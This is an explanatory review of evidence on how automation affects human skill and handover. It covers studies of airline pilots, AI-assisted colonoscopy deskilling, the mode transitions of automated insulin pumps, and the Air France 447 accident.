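For *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from the basic instruments, and compared four groups with different amounts of practice and training. They concluded that automation erodes fine motor skill, and that long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, need help to maintain it.

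The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become noticeably less precise without straying 300 feet from an altitude. Bainbridge therefore seems to have been right to expect that skill in timing and sizing corrections would fade, but the pilots in the NASA simulator had more serious trouble keeping track of the flight.

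It is harder to say how much of the skill loss comes from automation. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because the autopilot does the flying and partly because they seldom take off and land, so they would probably be rusty even without an autopilot. The comparison is better evidence that recent practice matters than that automation itself does harm.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

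One skill test in medicine involved real patients having colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

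Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that adopted AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

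The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall seems to have been mainly in the detection of less advanced growths.

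The clinics were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found less. The researchers could not check this properly because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Osmani also doubts that anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

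The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. It was steepest at the two clinics with the highest rates at the start, as one would expect if their high rates that autumn were due to chance.

The results of the examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same period, but not significantly (p is about 0.2). It was also below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. The lower rate is surprising if AI helps when it is on and only the doctors' unaided skill had changed. Either the doctors had come to search less carefully both with and without AI, or something else was lowering detection across the clinics. It isn't possible to tell from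 the study which explanation is right.

### Later studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was available and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

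| Examinations with at least one find | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction (Poland) or removal (Norway) | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, while the experienced ones showed no detectable gain. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The apparent improvement among the inexperienced doctors almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The inexperienced doctors who had started with lower rates performed fewer of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

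This result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

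Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be temporary, lasting only until people get used to working unaided again. That would reassure a clinic that gives up AI more than one whose AI suddenly fails. An average over a hundred examinations can easily hide poor performance in the first ten.

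A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, AI was in use throughout, but detection without it did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, ordinary learning over three years could have masked some loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study team included developers of the AI. It also wrongly states that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

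Worry about losing skills is more widespread than evidence of the loss. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish study. A lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy therefore looks possible but unproven. The case is stronger for pilots, who have gone without some kinds of practice for years rather than months.

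### What might keep people in practice

The obvious remedy is regular practice by hand. Casner and colleagues recommend more flying from the basic instruments, because following a steering display probably doesn't maintain a pilot's skill at scanning them. They also suggest practising navigation and diagnosis more often, perhaps on a computer-based simulator. Haslbeck and Hörmann propose manual-skills training, or moving long-haul pilots to short-haul routes more often. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI off.

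These proposals are sensible, but the studies behind them did not test any practice schedule, so there is no basis in them for choosing between an hour a week and a day a year. The 1971 study suggests that cognitive skills need practice more often than every four months, at least in people who have stopped flying altogether.

The study of the Polish clinics is hard to use as evidence for scheduled practice. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of the analysed examinations without it, which is far more practice than a clinic would normally schedule. If their skill really declined, this much practice didn't prevent it; otherwise, the study gives no reason to schedule practice. Perhaps doctors gain more from a day without AI if they set out to search carefully than if they treat it as an ordinary day with a missing tool.

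Another option is automation that leaves part of the task to the person. Pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered by hand with the display, and 7% when they used only the basic instruments. Having something to do evidently helps people stay attentive, but the experiment doesn't show that it preserves their skill over several years. Airlines already expect crews to check the navigation computer's work, for example by estimating when to begin the descent. Casner and colleagues think more active monitoring might help, but they doubt that people can keep paying attention to a machine that hardly ever fails. Giving pilots a task that the flight can't continue without is probably a more reliable way to keep their attention than instructing them to monitor.

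Practice also has to resemble the failures people will meet. In the NASA simulator, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. A pilot who knows in advance that the lesson is an airspeed failure doesn't have to work out what has failed, which is the hardest part.

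In a flight simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, airline pilots recovered from a stall less well when it took them by surprise. In another, pilots who had trained with varied and unpredictable faults coped better with a new surprise than pilots who had known what was coming during training. This supports training with unpredictable events, and shuffling the scenarios in a simulator session the airline already pays for costs little. It is harder to know whether the benefit lasts until a real surprise, which may be years away.

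A human-centred team could adopt any of these remedies, because dividing work between people and machines is part of its method. But a team that tests a product for only a few weeks won't see skills fade, and its users may well prefer the version that leaves them the least to do.

### What practice costs

Keeping people in practice by switching the automation off can worsen performance in the normal state. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that switches the AI off for 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies a year would leave about eight patients with adenomas that the doctor would have found with AI.

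If practice prevents a fall of 6 percentage points in unaided detection, and the AI is unavailable for 10 examinations a year, the practice helps 0.6 patients a year. It would break even if the AI were unavailable for about 135 examinations a year.

This calculation counts no benefit from practice when the AI is on, which may understate its value. A doctor who searches well might find growths that the AI misses. An improvement of slightly less than one percentage point across the other examinations would offset the whole loss, but only a very large study could detect it.

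How much patients lose on days without AI also depends on which doctors are practising. In Norway, the experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so their patients would have lost little or nothing on days without it. The inexperienced doctors gained about 8 percentage points, and they most need to learn the skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's level of skill in more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, which suggests that every doctor's patients lose something on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues, however, raise the possibility that trials exaggerate the benefit because the doctors in them search less well on their days without AI.

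The balance is different in aviation because a pilot can practise in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody, and a failure that the crew can't handle may kill everyone on board. Expensive training could therefore be worthwhile even for a failure that most pilots will never meet. Practising on passenger flights is harder to justify, though hand flying in quiet conditions probably adds only a small risk.

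### A study that would measure both states

The Norwegian trial measured the same doctors with and without AI, which makes it the closest to what is needed. It didn't compare different amounts of practice, so it can't show whether any practice schedule is worthwhile.

A better trial would randomly assign doctors to four groups for a year. One group would always use AI, another would practise without it one day in ten, and a third would finish inspecting each stretch of bowel before the AI showed its marks. A fourth would never use AI, which would reveal any change caused by the season, the patients or the workload. The researchers would record detection rates and inspection times throughout, including on practice days, to see whether practice lowered detection or slowed inspection. After one, four and twelve months, they would switch the AI off without notice and report the first unaided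 day separately from the rest.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both arrangements in turn. Any skill lost in the first period could still be missing in the second. Assigning each doctor to only one arrangement avoids this problem but requires more doctors.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group. If each doctor performed 20, that would take 41 doctors per group, and probably more because some doctors find many more adenomas than others. If AI really adds 8.1 percentage points, the test would also leave about 66 patients in each group with an undetected adenoma that the AI would have helped to find.

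The researchers could reduce that harm by running the AI silently and, before the examination ended, showing the doctor anything they had missed. But doctors who know that the AI will check their work may search less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. A trial with this safeguard would protect its patients, but it would measure how people perform with a backup that they wouldn't have in the reversionary state.

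Clinics can start by auditing performance with AI and without it as separate indicators, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. A clinic that reports only its overall detection rate could miss a decline in unaided skill until the AI fails.

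## Clinical trials and clinic records: insulin pumps that switch between automatic and manual

Some people with type 1 diabetes wear an insulin pump that can switch between automatic and manual dosing at any time, even while they are asleep. The pump stores its history, so researchers can see how long people spend in each mode over months of ordinary life. The automation often hands dosing back to the wearer, usually because something has gone wrong, whereas in the colonoscopy studies the date or the researchers determined when doctors worked without AI.

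### How the pump doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can lower glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness and, rarely, death.

Automated insulin delivery has four parts. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every five minutes, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The fourth part is the user, who estimates the carbohydrate in each meal, tells the pump to deliver insulin for it, and checks the sensor against finger-prick blood tests. Basal insulin is the steady background supply, and a bolus is a single extra dose.

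Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in September 2016, was the first such system on the market. Boughton and Hovorka explain in *New closed-loop insulin systems* (2021) that its type of algorithm responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. A reading of 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) therefore leads to more insulin if glucose is rising than if it is falling. The 670G automates only basal insulin, so users still have to dose for meals.

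### The four states of the 670G

The pump's modes match the four operating states fairly well. The details come from Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, which reproduces the regulator's 2016 summary, and from Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a help page for users.

| State | What the pump does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Auto Mode) | Adjusts basal insulin towards a target of 120 mg/dL | Doses for meals and calibrates the sensor |
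| Degraded (Safe Basal) | Delivers a fixed rate based on past doses and ignores current readings, for up to 90 minutes | Tests a finger-prick of blood or calibrates the sensor |
| Emergency (low glucose, in Manual Mode) | If the user has switched the feature on, sounds an alarm and suspends insulin for up to two hours | Treats the low glucose, and can cancel the suspension |
| Reversionary (Manual Mode) | Delivers a basal rate that the user has set | Watches glucose and corrects it |

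Of the four states, the reversionary state fits the pump least well, because a pump in Manual Mode still delivers insulin and may suspend delivery. Someone whose pump has broken altogether has to inject insulin.

A faulty car can stop at the roadside, but an insulin pump cannot safely stop for long, because a person without insulin will become ill. While glucose readings are in doubt, Safe Basal gives roughly the usual amount of insulin to avoid giving too much or too little. The user also has much longer to respond than a driver does, since the pump can suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose about 30 minutes ahead. But the user may be asleep, and insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops.

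### What forced users out of automatic mode

According to Medtronic's help page, the pump drops from Auto Mode into Safe Basal when:

- it has delivered its minimum dose for two and a half hours, or its maximum for four
- the sensor may be reading too low
- a finger-prick result differs from the sensor's reading by 35% or more
- no reading has arrived for more than five minutes.

Most of these require another finger-prick test. A brief loss of signal clears up by itself, but the user has to recalibrate once a calibration expires. If the user hasn't dealt with the cause after 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, some alarms also end automatic dosing, including those for high glucose and blocked insulin flow.

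Suppose the pump reaches its minimum-dose limit at 3 a.m. and sounds an alert. If the user doesn't get up and do a finger-prick glucose test, the pump will be in Manual Mode by 4:30.

To return to Auto Mode, the user needs a new finger-prick result and a working sensor, with no bolus or temporary basal rate in progress, according to Medtronic's *Returning to Auto Mode*. The pump must also have finished any warm-up period, the first of which takes 48 hours. On the later 770G, an alarm that resets the pump switches Auto Mode off and leads to a five-hour warm-up, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*.

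The pump alerts the user after four hours at the maximum dose, which follows Woods and Sarter's advice to show when automation is at its limit. But the alert comes at a single threshold instead of in stages, and it gives the user a task. Users who want to sleep undisturbed can turn off most of the alerts that ask for a blood test. The switch to Safe Basal is then nearly silent, and its main sign is a white outline around a symbol on the screen.

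The diabetes specialist Timothy Bailey, quoted in the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, says regulators saw the exits from automatic mode as a safety feature "because they perceived the standard of care as safe". That reasoning holds only if people do better by hand than the automation does with doubtful data. Regulators later accepted that automatic dosing was generally safer, and allowed the next system to have fewer rules.

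### Users who gave up automatic mode

Few signs of trouble appeared in the trial that supported the 670G's approval. Over three and a half months, the share of time that 123 people spent with their glucose in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, and nobody had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. The trial had no comparison group.

After clinics began prescribing the pump, Berget, Messer and colleagues followed people aged 2 to 25 who started on it during routine care (*Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world*, 2020). Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that about half were still using Auto Mode after six months, and that 30% had stopped using the system.

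*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 84 children and adults at Stanford for a year, during which about a third gave up Auto Mode. With so few patients, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly a half. According to Boughton and Hovorka's review, users gave up because of problems with the sensor and its calibration, the number of alarms, and the effort of keeping the pump in Auto Mode.

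Others kept using automatic mode, but for less of the time. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, a study of 71 children, average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months. Only six children stopped completely in that time, so others must have cut back. Differences between children also grew considerably.

None of these studies had a control group, and a patient may give up a pump for reasons unrelated to its design. Support from the clinic also seems to matter. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020) report no dropouts among children in Qatar who began with structured training. After a year, they were still spending 85.6% of their time in automatic mode. These children had come from daily injections and had never used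 a pump, so they may have judged the system's convenience by a lower standard.

In *Evaluation of hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery system in type 1 diabetes*, Eldib, Dhaver and colleagues found that users who stayed with the 670G felt less emotional burden from diabetes and worried less about low glucose after a year, although their sleep hadn't measurably improved.

The gap between the results of the approval trial and those from clinics suggests that testing with users is not enough. Medtronic tested the pump with users at home for months, but volunteers in a trial have staff to call and a reason to persist, and the drawbacks of frequent exits from automatic mode took time to build up.

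### The FLAIR trial

Medtronic's next algorithm left automatic mode much less often. Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults*, compared it with the 670G's in the FLAIR trial, which the US government's diabetes institute funded. The trial enrolled 113 people aged 14 to 29, an age group that finds glucose especially hard to control. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to start with one system and switch to the other after 12 weeks. Veeva's *Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists the same sensor for both systems and two versions of the 670G's software.

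| | Before the trial | 670G | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in automatic mode | – | 75% | 86% |
| Glucose in target range | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Glucose above 180 mg/dL in the daytime | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Glucose below 54 mg/dL | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| HbA1c (reflects average glucose over about three months) | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

The successor reduced high daytime glucose by about 2 to 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval), a small but well-established advantage. Time in the target range rose by four percentage points, or nearly an hour a day. Very low glucose was slightly rarer, which matters because a system can easily reduce high glucose by giving too much insulin. Participants spent about 3.4 hours a day out of automatic mode, down from 6, and the successor produced fewer alerts.

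One person using the successor had severe low glucose after taking extra insulin by hand. Bergenstal and colleagues judged the event unrelated to the treatment. Still, designers should probably anticipate that people will add their own correction when the pump is already making one. Each system had only about 26 person-years of use, far too few to compare the rates of such rare events.

Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas user-friendly option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that participants were highly satisfied. Their satisfaction is weaker evidence than the glucose readings, because they all knew which system they were using and that one of them was new.

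FLAIR comes closer to a direct test of redesigned transitions than the experiments on drivers and plant operators do. The same people used both versions at home for months. The transitions happened when a sensor failed or glucose stayed high, rather than on an experimenter's schedule, and they had real consequences for the participants.

The trial probably understates how much trouble the 670G's exits from automatic mode caused. To take part, people first had to show during a trial run that they would wear the sensor and average at least three finger-prick tests a day. This requirement may have excluded those most likely to give up on the 670G. Trial staff also trained everyone on each system, which may be why participants spent 75% of their time in the 670G's automatic mode, whereas the Australian children's use had dropped to 63%.

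### Better transitions or better dosing

It is harder to say why the successor did better, because several things changed at once. Unlike the 670G, it stayed in automatic mode when glucose was high. It could also aim for a lower target and deliver correction boluses automatically (McDermid, 2020, *FLAIR*). The 670G could only recommend a correction after a finger-prick test, and the user had to deliver it. The automatic corrections would have lowered glucose even if the rules for leaving automatic mode had stayed the same.

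The split is uncertain, but suppose, as a rough calculation, that participants out of automatic mode had their glucose in range 57% of the time, as they did before the trial. The 670G's overall figure of 63% then implies that they were in range 65% of the time in automatic mode, since 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 57 = 63. If the successor had kept them in automatic mode for longer without dosing any better, the overall figure would have been 0.86 × 65 + 0.14 × 57, or about 64%. On this assumption, extra time in automatic mode explains only about one of the four points gained.

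But the 670G left automatic mode partly because glucose was high, so glucose control may have been worse than average in the hours outside it. If glucose was in range for only 40% of those hours, the same calculation gives about 66.4%, and extra time in automatic mode explains more than three of the four points. Even this estimate could be misleading, because glucose that was already high would have stayed high for a while in either mode. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much of the difference came from the extra time in automatic mode.

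A trial with four versions of the software, one for each combination of old and new dosing with old and new rules for leaving automatic mode, could separate the effects of the two changes. FLAIR tested only two of these combinations. Combining the old dosing with the new rules would need some care, because a pump that had been delivering its maximum dose for four hours would stay in automatic mode with no further way to lower glucose. It could still sound an alert while doing so.

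Even then the two changes would not be fully independent. Automatic corrections lower high glucose, which was one trigger for exits from automatic mode, so better dosing reduces the number of transitions whatever the rules are. This complicates the statistical analysis but is not necessarily a problem for a human-centred design team, whose job includes deciding whether the pump or the user delivers a correction.

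More important for the claim, the trial also doesn't show whether the successor came from a human-centred process, or that people became better at taking control. The successor helped mostly by requiring them to take control less often. To test takeover, researchers would need to record how soon users responded to each exit from automatic mode, what they did, and how their glucose changed over the next few hours.

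### The successor in ordinary use

Medtronic sells the new algorithm in its 780G pump. In the pump's main US trial, which had 157 participants and no comparison group, people spent 95% of their time in automatic mode. Those who had previously used a 670G had spent only 33% of their time in automatic mode with that pump, according to The Hospitalist. That figure is probably not typical, because people who volunteer to try a replacement may be unusually unhappy with what they have. Participants left automatic mode 1.3 times a week, and the device started 71% of those exits. That is about 48 forced exits a year, which is often enough to keep users familiar with them without taking up much of the week.

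A trial in New Zealand produced similar figures (96% of the time in automatic mode and 1.2 exits a week). It compared the new algorithm with a pump that could only suspend insulin, so it can't show how much less often the new algorithm exits automatic mode than the 670G does.

Clinic records show a similar pattern. Tornese, Buzzurro and colleagues (2021), in *Six-Month Effectiveness of Advanced vs. Standard Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, looked back at 44 young patients in Italy. After six months, HbA1c was 7.1% in those using the 780G and 7.7% in those using the 670G. The difference was larger than in FLAIR, but the patients were not randomly assigned. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, 28 children who moved to the 780G soon spent more than 99% of the time in automatic mode.

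People using other makers' systems also stay in automatic mode most of the time. *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, lists trials of two rival systems. Several groups in these trials, from toddlers to people over 60, spent 93% to 97% of their time in automatic mode, although the figure was only 71% in a 2018 trial of one of the systems. These results make it less likely that users of the 670G gave up because they disliked automation itself.

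Later records will be harder to interpret. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for an updated 780G describes changes to how the pump calculates corrections, and the update works only with newer sensors. If exits from automatic mode become even rarer, the sensor may contribute as much as the software.

The latest trials mostly compare automation with usual treatment. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes one in people aged 12 to 25 whose HbA1c was above 8.5%. After six months, HbA1c was 0.77 percentage points lower with an advanced system than with usual treatment, a large benefit in a group that clinics struggle to help. But participants' psychological and social wellbeing did not improve. An earlier trial by the same researchers, with a less advanced system, had found better quality of life. Better glucose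 control doesn't guarantee that a system feels less burdensome, so a team needs to measure both.

### Faults that remain

A wrong sensor reading is the most worrying silent failure. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for the 670G warns that a falsely high reading could make the pump deliver too much insulin and also prevent the low-glucose alarm and suspension. Dosing and the alarm depend on the same sensor, so one fault can affect both. A finger-prick test checks the sensor independently. Doing fewer tests makes a pump easier to live with but leaves more time for a bad reading to go unnoticed. Fewer tests are probably worthwhile if the sensor is accurate, though FLAIR was too small to show whether they raise the risk of rare, severe harm.

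*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a 2026 case report on a child, describes how pressure on a sensor can produce a falsely low glucose reading. The system then suspends insulin that the child needs, glucose rebounds, and the caregivers have to step in. Repeated false alarms can wear caregivers out until they respond less carefully. A single case can't show how common this is, but *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, reports that faulty sensors, problems at the site where insulin enters the body and lost connections between devices still disrupt automatic dosing.

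Serious harm can coincide with a transition between modes. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, which pooled trials of an early system, reports two adults who had severe low glucose about an hour after the wireless link to the pump failed. The algorithm had already suspended their insulin because it predicted a low. Both had a history of not feeling the symptoms of low glucose. Exercise probably contributed in one case, and in the other the user seems to have accidentally delivered too much insulin while changing the tubing at night. Both recovered. The lost link may not have caused either event, but, as on the iced-up aircraft, the automation stopped when a problem was already developing.

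A better pump may also leave its users less prepared to manage without it. According to The Hospitalist, automatic corrections supplied 36% of the insulin in FLAIR, partly making up for meal doses that teenagers had missed. One patient in the New Zealand trial said, "I forgot I had diabetes today". That is a benefit for someone who has to think about the disease at every meal. It could become a risk if the pump breaks on holiday and a user who has been skipping meal doses for two years has to calculate every one. FLAIR, in which participants used each system for 12 weeks, did not test this. In a follow-up study, long-term users could spend a closely supervised day in Manual Mode, and researchers could compare their doses with the ones they would have chosen before they got the pump.

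## Accident investigations: aircraft whose automation changed state in flight

Airliners record cockpit voices as well as flight data, so after a crash investigators can often match each change in the automation with what the pilots said and did. An insulin pump's memory, by contrast, shows when the pump left automatic mode but not what its user thought was happening. Accident investigations also cover real failures that catch crews unprepared, which experimenters can rarely arrange. However, investigators mostly study flights that ended in disaster.

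### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator.

The trouble began with the three Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three briefly. The aircraft's computers compare the three speeds, and when these conflict badly, the autopilot disconnects and the flight controls change from "normal law" to "alternate law", which has fewer protections.

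The crew lost the autopilot entirely, while the flight-control computers kept working in a degraded state. The most important protection these computers provide is against stalls. A wing stalls and loses lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack), and the remedy is to lower the nose. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law the pilot has only a warning.

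The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

| Time (UTC) | What changed | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Normal to degraded: autopilot disconnects, alternate law begins | An alarm and a red message about the autopilot, but no message that the speeds were unreliable |
| 2:10:10 and 2:10:13 | Two brief stall warnings | A synthetic voice, for 0.9 and then 0.4 seconds |
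| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers | 223 knots on the left, while the standby instrument is still wrong |
| 2:10:51 | Degraded to emergency: the aircraft approaches a stall | A continuous stall warning, soon followed by shaking |
| About 2:11:06 | The remaining speed displays recover | Three matching speeds, at 185 knots |
| About 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops, although the stall continues | No stall warning and no valid speeds |
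| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose | Valid speeds return, and so does the stall warning |

The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The probes were no longer blocked for most of that time, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law until impact, so the crew never regained stall protection.

### A fast takeover that went wrong

The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over almost at once, saying "I have the controls". Within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. A slower takeover would have done less harm, as in some of the driving experiments.

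Both co-pilots noticed the loss of speed readings within about 11 seconds but had more trouble understanding it. The central warning display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. The law had changed because the computers' monitoring had detected a pattern typical of iced probes, but the crew received no message explaining this. The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

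The flight director, two bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, added to the confusion. The bars vanished when the speeds conflicted and returned automatically whenever two speeds agreed. By 2:10:26 they had returned in a mode set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and when the continuous stall warning began, they indicated slightly more nose-up. Nobody called out the change of mode. The BEA thinks the bars may have confirmed the pilot's belief that the stall warning was false.

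The stall warning also gave confusing feedback. When all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors. During this stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped after 54 seconds, while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning started again when the pilot briefly, and correctly, lowered the nose. Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems should fail obviously applies to warnings too, because a crew can't easily tell whether a warning has stopped because the danger is over or because it has lost its data.

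Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have registered it amid the other sounds, or they may have heard it and disbelieved it. The pilot flying later said he had the impression of having too much speed, and he pulled the thrust back to idle, which fits the second explanation. The BEA could not establish which explanation was right.

### Thirteen crews who kept control

The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and a stall warning sounded on nine. None of the aircraft left its safe flight envelope. Their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents.

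The crews nevertheless did much of what Air France 447's crew did. The BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. Four crews didn't correctly identify the problem. In 17 crew accounts, some of them from these crews, many pilots had considered the stall warning inconsistent with their situation.

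This comparison is probably the most useful evidence in the investigation. It suggests that crews could not easily diagnose the fault from the display, and that they usually still survived because they kept the aircraft steady. Failing to use the procedure therefore can't by itself explain the accident.

Thirteen successes out of 13 don't show that crews nearly always cope, because the true failure rate could still be about 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The flights also weren't a random sample, since the BEA could use only those with enough data. The BEA left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because there was no crew report. On that flight both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. They recovered, but the pitch reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times.

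The BEA asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way, to judge how far the accident depended on these particular pilots. It considered it normal that the crew were surprised and typical that they missed the procedure. It found it fairly easy to understand why the pilot first pulled on the stick, but harder to understand why the pilot kept pulling. Possible reasons include stress, a wish to climb out of the cloud and attention fixed on the aircraft's rolling.

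### What changed afterwards, and the criminal case

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, on subjects as varied as cockpit design, pilot training and the search for wreckage. On cockpit design, it asked regulators to review:

- how the flight director returns after disappearing, and what it shows during a stall warning
- whether crews need a dedicated message when the computers detect a specific fault such as iced probes
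- how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds
- whether pilots should have a direct display of the angle of attack.

It called for training in flying by hand at high altitude, including approaches to a stall, and for exercises that include surprise. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since required airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control.

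The quickest change was to the probes. In 2009 the European regulator required airlines to replace the type fitted to the lost aircraft. Air France had received its first batch of a newer type six days before the accident. According to the Associated Press article *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Airbus had known of problems with such probes since at least 2002.

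In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the 2009 crash, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused it. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

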